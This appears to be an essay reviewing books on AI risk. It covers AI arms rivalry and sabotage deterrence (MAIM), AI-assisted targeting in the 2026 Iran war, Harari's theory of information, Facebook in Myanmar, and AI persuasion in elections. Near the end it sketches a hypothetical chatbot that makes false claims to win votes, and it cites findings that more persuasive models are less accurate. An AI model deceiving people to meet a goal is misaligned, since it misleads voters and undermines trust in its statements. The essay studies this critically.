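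Most reviewers who discussed the size of the stakes agreed with the authors. Bayesian Investor, despite those objections, judged them "mostly correct about AI being a big deal". Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, found their points about the unchecked power of companies most persuasive. Losey recommended the book, though he found Kissinger's philosophical passages difficult. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, compared the feeling it left to the eve of a world war, and reported that the authors give humanity a decade "at most" to get things right.

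Reiss also thought that the authors "don't seem optimistic", but Schmidt recalls in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, written two years after Kissinger's death, that they felt "fundamentally optimistic" when they wrote the book. The book should have made their outlook clear to a careful reader. Bayesian Investor also couldn't tell whether the authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy.

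## AI rivalry between states: deterrence, arms control and weapons

*Genesis* is more definite about war than about dignity, probably because Kissinger spent his career working on how hostile states avoid destroying each other. He and his co-authors worry less about any single AI weapon than about the balance of power, the rough equality that stops one state from dominating the rest. The shortest version of their reasoning is *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie adapted from the book.

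### The fear of coming second

The three imagine a government that has just acquired superintelligence. It would probably want first to stop anyone else from getting it, and it would assume that its rivals were thinking the same way. It could do this without open war. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers uncovered in 2010, reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and an AI system might sabotage a rival's laboratory while hiding its role far better.

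Anyone who expects sabotage has a reason to work in secret. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission, and he rightly concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. Kissinger and his co-authors expect AI developers to "go dark" in the same way, or even to publish misleading research. A lead would be hard to measure even without secrecy, since a larger model isn't always better and a single breakthrough could change who is ahead. Leaders who cannot tell whether they are ahead, and who fear that "there is no such thing as second place", will put speed and secrecy before safety.

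This is a version of the security dilemma, in which each state's effort to protect itself makes the others less safe. It explains well how two frightened governments could behave recklessly without either wanting a war. But it depends on the belief that coming second is fatal, and so far it hasn't been. America's lead of some months has not given it power over China. The authors would say that superintelligence will be different, which is possible, but they mostly assume it.

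They also doubt that states will stay in charge. Companies might form alliances and take over government functions, competing for users' loyalty rather than land. Or small groups, some of them religious, might use freely available AI to run their own affairs, much as Suleyman imagines. The chip rules are evidence against a corporate takeover, at least for now. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, and the US government still decides which countries it may sell to.

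### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Weeks before Kissinger died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published a proposal for dealing with this rivalry. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked Presidents Biden and Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they assessed the risks of AI and what they were doing about them. American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually there would be an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

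Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison reject proposals to pause AI development, abolish it or put it under the control of a world body, because each would require leading states to give up sovereignty. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if all other countries renounced them, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison claim that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

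Kissinger saw a partial exception as President Nixon's national security adviser. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning them and secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. So a great power can give up a terrible weapon, at least when it has nuclear weapons to fall back on, but without inspections, countries that cheat on a ban can gain an advantage over those that comply.

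Kissinger and Allison thought AI would be very difficult to inspect because warheads are physical objects and AI is "conceptual". They were partly right, but an inspector could count the chips used to train a leading model, which fill huge buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The count would not show what the chips were used for, since a data center that answers customers' questions one day could be training a system to design weapons the next. Counting the chips is also harder than it sounds, as Nvidia found when it audited Megaspeed.

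Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is built by companies rather than governments, and Kissinger and Allison feared that these competing firms would give too little weight to the national interest. They overlook one way private ownership helps arms control. Because companies advertise their models, publish some of their methods and lose employees to competitors, Washington and Beijing know much more about each other's AI than they would if their armies were building it.

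The third difference they saw between AI and nuclear weapons was speed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missile launchers in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. If an AI treaty took as long after the release of ChatGPT, it would be signed in 2049. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

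The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading while aiming export controls at China. Nuclear arms control, a model for controlling AI, has also weakened. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

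The talks have taken place, though, and have achieved a little. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Then in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Kissinger and Allison would recognize the incident channel as the sort of modest first step they had in mind, although it does not limit what either country builds.

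### Deterrence by sabotage

When Schmidt discussed *Genesis* with Allison at Harvard in November 2024, his recommendations drew heavily on Cold War agreements, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Less than four months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) took a harsher line, proposing sabotage, which *Genesis* had described as a danger, as a means of keeping the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

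They call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. If that state lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too.
3. So its rivals are threatened either way, and no promise of good behavior will reassure them.
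4. They are able to stop the project, because it depends on vast data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security.
5. Each state knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. A company that achieved it might turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. A rival state would start with spying and covert interference with training runs, and might escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing the data centers. To avoid a war by mistake, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke them and to build data centers far from cities. They also want methods of verification, including AI-assisted inspections. Deterrence is one part of a larger strategy, which includes keeping dangerous capabilities from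 terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its superintelligence program whether it stops or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try.

Suppose a state gains G if its bid succeeds and loses C if the bid is sabotaged, both compared with holding back. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the bid is worth making when (1 − s) × G > s × C, or s < G ÷ (G + C). If C is zero, as the RAND objection implies, only certain sabotage will deter the state. If C equals G, a chance of just over one half is enough.

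Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that ignoring smaller acts of sabotage would reveal its intentions. They could add that a state whose data centers burn down also loses the ordinary AI it would have kept by giving up only recursion. A state therefore does lose something if its project is sabotaged. But by their own account, superintelligence would give a state the power to rule the world, and the loss would have to be enormous to match that gain. The more decisive superintelligence is, the more reason states have to sabotage a rival's project, and the harder it is to deter them from starting their own.

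### Knowing when to strike

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the scheme has a more basic weakness because states cannot see what they are supposed to deter. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that counting chips and data centers misses advances in methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than competing American models, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come too fast for spies to report, or be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself raise tensions, because an agent watching a project can also steal from it.

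False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 2 years out of 100, and spies detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over a century that gives 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about five in six alarms are false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. These numbers are invented, but any rare event produces this pattern unless false alarms are even rarer.

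Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without their scheme, and that the scheme at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

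The first reply is sound, but the power grid is a poor comparison. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, so only the punishment is uncertain, whereas with recursion it is unclear whether the offense has taken place. Helping with research differs only in degree from doing all of it, and outsiders would have to judge that degree from the heat coming off a roof.

Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States was at war with Iran five months after they made the comparison.

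Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect those projects by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Resilience is almost the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centers to stay vulnerable. Mazarr thinks nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other, a protection that MAIM gives up.

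Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no moment at which one side is helpless. If he is right, there is no need to bomb data centers. If AI that improves itself can produce an overwhelming lead within months, hardened data centers would protect a project that everyone else has reason to fear. AI has advanced fast enough in 2026 that Mazarr seems slightly overconfident, but progress has also been uneven, as he predicted. His policy is safer for now, because a government that wrongly expected a gradual transition could still change course but could not undo a mistaken attack on a rival's data centers.

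### The case for building AI weapons

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska say they think the danger lies in America's best engineers refusing to build weapons. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells data systems to armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is his colleague there.

Karp and Zamiska credit nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers from fighting one another for some eighty years, and they believe that software is now replacing the bomb as the basis of deterrence. They argue that America's rivals will build AI weapons whether or not Americans object. They complain that Silicon Valley, whose early growth depended on military contracts, has devoted its talent to shopping, advertising and photo-sharing. One of their examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google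 let its contract for the program lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Karp and Zamiska want a new Manhattan Project to keep the most advanced battlefield AI under the exclusive control of the United States and its allies.

They are right that one country's refusal would not stop the others. An army that refused to use AI could lose to one that used it, and the people it was defending would suffer. But this is an argument against one country giving up AI weapons on its own, not against limits that both sides accept. The biological weapons treaty shows why such limits need inspections, so inspections are worth working on.

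Exclusive control is the more dangerous part of the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and move to stop it. A country could build targeting software and drone swarms without such a project, since they are far from superintelligence. But it would be much harder to convince Beijing that a secret, government-funded program to stay permanently ahead in military AI was only about drones.

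### Maven and the school in Minab

After Google withdrew, Palantir took up work on Maven. Its Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon made the system a permanent program in March 2026 and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in that year's war with Iran. Its use in that war is the largest test so far of whether people can stay in control of decisions at the speed AI allows.

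On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, though counts vary. Trump publicly blamed Iran. American forces were using Maven at the time, and *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

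The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Most public information comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the article, which presents AI as one cause among several. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic problem as a military record that did not reflect changes to the site.

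Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

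Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. Software that shows an officer an outdated record is working as designed if the military supplied that record. People have also made this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. If AI contributed at Minab, it probably did so by leaving people less time to notice the error.

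A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have just under half an hour for each, which is enough time to compare a target with its file but hardly enough to find out that the file is wrong. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war began, so people had longer to check them than the average suggests, and someone could have ordered a new photograph.

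In their 2024 essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie predicted that AI would make weapons "unprecedentedly exact" and narrow the gap between what an attacker intends and what happens. But a precise missile narrows that gap only if the attacker knows what is in the building, and there isn't much evidence yet that AI improves this knowledge. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. This doesn't prove AI was responsible, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, but it doesn't support the claim that AI makes war more humane.

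Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Amodei's description is accurate, the Minab strike would have complied with that agreement. A person can approve a target without having the time or the information to reject it, so a useful rule would have to require both. Hudson proposes a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. A limit on the age of the evidence would help prevent such harm. For example, nobody could approve a strike on a building unless an analyst had confirmed its current use within the past month.

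Karp and Zamiska would object that an enemy won't wait while Americans check their files. This is a serious objection when the target is a missile launcher that can drive away in ten minutes, but it doesn't apply to a school, which can't move.

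## Harari's theory of information and AI as a participant in it

American forces had more information in the Iran war than armies had in any earlier war, yet missiles still hit the school at Minab, apparently in part because of an outdated record. In *Nexus*, Harari asks why people are so good at gathering information and power and so bad at using them wisely. He argues that people get power by cooperating in large numbers, and that the beliefs that hold a large group together often make it unwise. He blames these beliefs rather than individual greed or pride.

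### Connection instead of truth

Harari opposes what he calls the naive view of information, which holds that enough information leads to truth and that truth brings power and wisdom. On this view, the cure for a falsehood is more information. Harari finds the view in Ronald Reagan's remark that information is "the oxygen of the modern age" and in Google's mission to organize the world's information. Bill Gates, who once held this view, says of Harari on the paperback's opening pages that "he's right and I was wrong".

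Harari grants that the naive view is sometimes correct. Over two generations of the poet Goethe's family, only three of twelve children reached adulthood. By 2020 more than 95 percent of the world's children lived past fifteen, which doctors could not have achieved without sharing huge amounts of medical data.

Harari thinks most information doesn't describe anything. A marching song keeps soldiers in step whether or not its words are true. Astrology is false, yet Roman emperors consulted astrologers before making decisions, and the astrology business was worth $12.8 billion in 2021. The Bible is wrong about what causes epidemics, but it has connected billions of people, who built temples and legal systems together. He therefore defines information as whatever connects different points into a network. Some information connects people by being accurate, as the television pictures of the first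 moon landing did, but most is produced without the effort that accuracy takes.

Engineers also measure information without asking whether it is true. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, a signal that could take n equally likely forms carries log₂ n bits. One of Harari's examples is Sarah Aaronsohn, who spied for the British in Ottoman Palestine during the First World War and signaled to their ships by opening or closing a shutter. The shutter had two positions, so it carried at most one bit, whether or not her report was correct.

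The Publishers Weekly reviewer found Harari's historical arguments prone to circular logic, and this is partly due to his definition of information. If information is whatever connects, no historical evidence could show it failing to connect. The definition is also too broad, since a road or a shared well connects people too. Accuracy matters too, since Aaronsohn's signals were useful to the British only if her spies had counted the Ottoman soldiers correctly.

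Harari could fairly reply that he needed a working definition of information for history, and that he still defines truth as an accurate representation of reality. His main claim doesn't depend on his definition of information. He only has to show that a message can hold a group together without being true, which is hard to deny, since the world's religions unite their followers but contradict one another.

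### How more information can make people more wrong

The naive view works when people's errors are independent. Suppose 101 doctors separately investigate the cause of an epidemic, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98 percent of the time. But if everyone copies the first doctor, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, however many doctors there are. And if the doctors judge separately but a shared prejudice lowers each one's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

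This calculation, which Harari doesn't make, explains his best example. In the 1480s the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer wrote *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for hunting members of an imaginary satanic conspiracy. According to Shortform's summary, he falsely presented his ideas as the position of the Catholic Church. The book outsold Copernicus, according to Wink's (2025) notes on *Nexus*. Judges who believed in the conspiracy tortured suspects until they confessed to it and named others. Each confession looked like new evidence but only repeated what the judges already believed. The hunts killed tens of thousands of people.

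This account has some statistical support. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) studied 553 cities and found that trials tended to increase after new editions of Kramer's book. Still, the worst persecution began about seventy years after the first edition, so printing can't be the whole explanation. The economists Leeson and Russ argued in *Witch Trials* (2018) that Catholic and Protestant authorities competed for followers by showing how zealously they fought the devil.

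### Truth, order and self-correction

Harari thinks a powerful network needs order as well as truth. A government that wants an atomic bomb needs physicists who have the facts right. It also has to get miners, builders and soldiers to cooperate, and it can do this with a story that isn't true. These two needs conflict. People who keep finding errors in the story may stop cooperating, but rulers who punish everyone who finds an error will sooner or later act on a false belief.

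Harari uses the term "self-correcting mechanism" for a means by which an institution finds and admits its own errors. Science has journals that publish refutations, and a researcher can become famous by writing one. Democracies have elections, courts and newspapers. According to Kirkus Reviews, Harari also praises the US Constitution for allowing amendments.

He contrasts this with the Bible. Believers wanted a book free of human error, but people had to decide what went into it. In 367, Bishop Athanasius of Alexandria listed the 27 books that now make up the New Testament, and church councils in North Africa adopted the same list in the 390s. The list includes a letter that tells women to learn in silence, and it leaves out a popular story about Thecla, a woman who preached and baptized herself. Later Christians could not amend the text, so they argued about what it meant, and the Church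 claimed the right to settle the argument. Harari concludes that if people come to regard an AI as infallible, power will pass to whoever builds it or interprets its answers.

Dictatorships have a similar weakness, because they try to send all information to one center and frighten the people who might correct it. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. But Harari doesn't claim that self-correction always makes an institution stronger. He calls the Catholic Church perhaps the most successful institution in history, possibly because its weak self-correcting mechanisms allowed it to hold together.

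The Philosophics blog post *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* objects that Harari overestimates how quickly and how well self-correcting mechanisms work. One of Harari's examples supports the objection. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a type of crystal that textbooks called impossible, and the head of his research group asked him to leave the group. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

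Harari's division between churches and sciences is also too neat. In 1611 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías began interviewing hundreds of people who had confessed to witchcraft, and found no proof that any of the witchcraft had happened. The Inquisition, one of the harshest bodies in the Catholic Church, tightened its rules of evidence in 1614 and nearly stopped executing witches, long before many secular courts elsewhere in Europe did. It had a central council that reviewed local cases, which supports Harari's belief in self-correcting mechanisms but shows that a religious institution can have a good one.

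### Is the history too thin?

The harshest review was the New Zealand Listener's *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024). Its reviewer called the thesis "radically reductionist" and thought it needed far more evidence. For example, Harari claims that large-scale democracy was impossible before modern information technology, and the reviewer cites the elected magistrates of the Roman Republic against him. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Roman citizens had to go to Rome to vote and most lived too far away. The reviewer makes a better objection that Harari hardly discusses language, the oldest human information network.

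Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) was more generous. The reviewer agreed that Harari sometimes cherry-picks, but found his historical perspective fresh and pointed out that a popular historian has to choose a viewpoint. Konch (2025), in *Review of "Nexus"*, called the book timely and incisive. Suleyman, whose own book Harari had endorsed, called *Nexus* "deeply important" on the paperback.

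Harari's few well-chosen historical stories can illustrate how an information network goes wrong, but not how often. He says he isn't trying to predict the future from the past, so his warning about AI has to rest mostly on what AI does.

### AI as a member of the network

A printing press could make thousands of copies of Kramer's book, but people had to write it, decide to print it and act on it. Harari argues that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent," he writes. Until recently every chain of information ran through human beings; a tax register, for example, had no effect until a clerk read it. Today one program can calculate a person's credit score and another can refuse the loan, without anybody looking at either result. In Iran, a camera system identifies women who are not wearing headscarves in their cars and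 texts them a threat within seconds. Harari notes that this leaves no time for a human to review the decision.

Harari exaggerates slightly in calling AI the first technology to make decisions by itself, since a landmine also determines whom it kills without human input. But the person who laid the mine knows exactly what sets it off, whereas the developers of an AI system often can't predict what it will do in a new situation. Harari is right if he means that AI is the first technology to make a wide range of choices its makers did not specify. His claim that AI can create new ideas has held up well, now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

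Harari likes to read "AI" as "alien intelligence", because it reaches its decisions in a way unlike ours and people control less and less of what it produces. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, illustrates this with AlphaGo, as Suleyman does, and cites a winning move from 2016 that baffled expert players. Robinson regards AI as a simulation of thought, and notes that Harari is careful about the word "goal", because a program has no desires. Harari's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since a program that refuses a loan affects the applicant whether or not the program feels anything.

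"Alien" fits AlphaGo better than it fits a chatbot, which learns from human writing and has picked up many human habits. That may make a chatbot more influential. In an earlier essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, Harari wrote that AI threatens civilization by mastering language, which people use to make laws, money and religions. A chatbot trained on existing scriptures might have less trouble starting a religion than a truly alien writer would.

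### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example of a machine acting inside a human network is the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Hatred of them goes back to the early twentieth century, according to Literary Review's *Are you outraged yet*, and serious violence broke out in 2012, as the government was lifting its controls on the media. Cheap phones spread through the country over the next few years. In August 2013, according to an extract from a book about Facebook in the Daily Maverick, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he wanted to connect the next five billion people. He came close to succeeding in Myanmar, where Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* says Facebook was on every phone. In 2014 the company had a single reviewer who could read Burmese.

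In July of that year the Buddhist monk Wirathu shared a false rape accusation against Muslims on Facebook. Riots followed in Mandalay, and two people died. Calls to destroy the Rohingya multiplied over the next three years. On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about thirty police posts, and the army responded with killings, rapes and village burnings. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

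Harari contrasts Wirathu with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob it would have to kill him too. In a passage reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *Facebook algorithms what they do*, he writes that in the contest between such men "the algorithms were the kingmakers". Facebook could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but its algorithms spread hateful conspiracy theories.

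A simplified calculation shows how this could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting it or telling the program to prefer hatred. The program scores each post by how likely it predicts a user is to react, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Suppose the score is the chance of a click plus five times the chance of a share. A sermon that 10 percent of users would click and 1 percent would share scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. A rumor about a rape that 12 percent would click and 6 percent would share scores 0.12 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.42. The rumor appears first, so more people see it, and its author learns to post more like it.

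The UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that its response had been "slow and ineffective". The mission did not say how much violence the posts had caused, and it asked for an independent investigation of that question. Facebook admitted later that year it had not done enough.

Amnesty International put more of the blame on the software. In its 2022 report, quoted by Werdmuller, it found that the company's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted content" that incited hatred of the Rohingya from as early as 2012. Amnesty also cited an internal document showing that more than 70 percent of the views of a video of Wirathu came from Facebook suggesting it to people who were watching something else. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* examines other leaked papers that show how little hate speech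 the company removed.

But people planned much of the campaign. Myanmar sent military officials to Russia to study online propaganda, according to The Ethics Centre's *Do algorithms spell doom for humanity*. In 2024 a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reported that the army had secretly run a network of 43 Facebook pages, some apparently about celebrities and entertainment. Investigators found more than 10,000 hateful posts on the pages from the second half of 2017.

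One can object that the algorithm was not an agent, because soldiers wrote the posts, engineers chose the formula, and executives ignored warnings for years. Calling it an agent could also let Facebook blame its own software, which wouldn't help the victims. Harari does not excuse the people involved, but he replies in *Nexus* that even if the algorithms deserve only 1 percent of the blame, this was still the first ethnic cleansing that was partly the fault of decisions by a nonhuman intelligence.

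The objection is right about Facebook's program in 2017, which could do very little besides rank posts. It couldn't write a rumor, argue with a doubter or change its own formula, so calling it an "agent" overstates what it could do. AI systems that can write rumors and argue with doubters are now common, so Myanmar is more useful as a warning about these newer systems than as an example of AI acting as an agent.

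Nobody knows how many people would have died in Myanmar if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order. The best evidence comes from other countries and is mixed. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts in Germany predicted attacks on refugees mainly where many people used Facebook, and that the link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in how polarized they were. But Americans had many other sources of news, while most users in Myanmar used little of the internet beyond Facebook.

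### Harari's remedies

Harari doesn't want to abolish these networks. Bookishelf's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* lists four principles he proposes for keeping them democratic:

- Benevolence: whoever collects information about people must use it to help them, as a doctor does, and not to manipulate them.
- Decentralization: no government or company may hold all the information. For example, the police should not be able to search everyone's medical records, even if a single database would be more efficient.
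- Mutuality: if officials and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too.
- Room for change and rest: a system must not fix people in place because of their past, and it must not push them to change all the time either.

The second and third are self-correcting mechanisms, because they leave someone outside the center who can notice an error and say so. Benevolence is weaker, because people with good intentions still need someone to check them. Facebook's managers believed they were helping people by connecting them. The fourth matters most when a score stays with a person. A woman who went bankrupt at 25 should be able to get a mortgage at 45, but if a network keeps her record forever, she won't be able to unless lawmakers require it.

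Harari also wants governments to ban machines from posing as people, just as they ban counterfeit money. Citizens can't discuss how to govern themselves if half the participants are programs posing as their neighbors. A chatbot could still give medical advice if it were clearly labeled as a chatbot. The comparison with money conveys the harm but understates how hard the ban would be to enforce. A shopkeeper can hold a banknote up to the light, but nobody can reliably tell from a paragraph whether a person wrote it. Websites could require proof of identity, but that would prevent a dissident in Myanmar from posting anonymously.

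### AI ads and voters in 2026

People first saw AI-made political advertising on a large scale in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) that the spending was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That ratio makes the growth sound more dramatic than it was, because it implies that only about $60,000 was spent in 2024. The research firm AdImpact had projected $10.8 billion of political advertising for the whole election cycle, so AI ads probably made up less than 2 percent of it.

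Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage. Others made deepfakes, such as a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never delivered, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them had no disclosure of this.

No one seems to have published a measurement yet of how these ads affected voters. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90 percent of them, and the Democrats won the midterms. That result doesn't suggest that AI ads control elections, though it is weak evidence because the ads may have reduced the size of the defeat. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 experiments on ordinary political ads in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* and found an average effect on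 vote choice of less than one percentage point.

These ads test only the less interesting half of Harari's theory, because people commissioned them, approved them and paid to show them, so AI was a tool. AI takes part in the network when it talks to voters itself, and here the measured effects are larger. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video ads in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. But the participants were paid volunteers, and a campaign would have to find a way to get undecided voters to talk to its chatbot.

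Research is mixed on whether truth loses in such conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a chatbot using accurate, specific evidence reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. This supports the naive view, at least when the information addresses a person's actual reasons. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. So a campaign that cares only about winning has a reason to choose the less truthful chatbot, which is the sort of incentive Harari worries about.

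Lawmakers have begun to adopt his ban in limited forms. Since 2019 California has forbidden people to pass off a bot as a person to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026 it has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise. A similar European Union rule, covering most AI systems that talk to people, took effect in August 2026. None of these rules would reliably have stopped the Texas deepfake, because it was a video rather than a conversation. Laws against deceptive political videos also face free speech objections in the United States, where a federal judge struck down one of California's on that ground in 2025.

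Disclosure will probably help most against fake crowds, where one person runs a thousand accounts to make an opinion look popular. It will do less to stop a single chatbot from changing someone's mind. Lin's volunteers knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them.

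## Misuse and misalignment: where each book places the danger

A campaign that orders a chatbot to lie to voters is misusing it. If the campaign tells the chatbot only to win votes, and the chatbot starts making false claims because they win more votes, the problem is misalignment. Voters may end up with the same false beliefs in both cases, but punishing dishonest campaigners would prevent only the deliberate lies. The three main books all allow for both dangers but differ over which comes first.

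| | *The Coming Wave* | *Nexus* | *Genesis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the harm | People with cheap, powerful tools, and governments that overreact to them | AI systems with badly chosen goals, and the rulers and companies that rely on them | Rival states and companies, and eventually machines that nobody controls |
| How | Engineered diseases and cyberattacks, then mass surveillance | Huge numbers of decisions that no person reviews | Sabotage and pre-emptive attack during a race, or a superintelligence without human values |
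| How soon | Misuse within a few years, misalignment in about ten (Suleyman's 2023 estimate) | Already under way | In the run-up to the first superintelligence, with no date |
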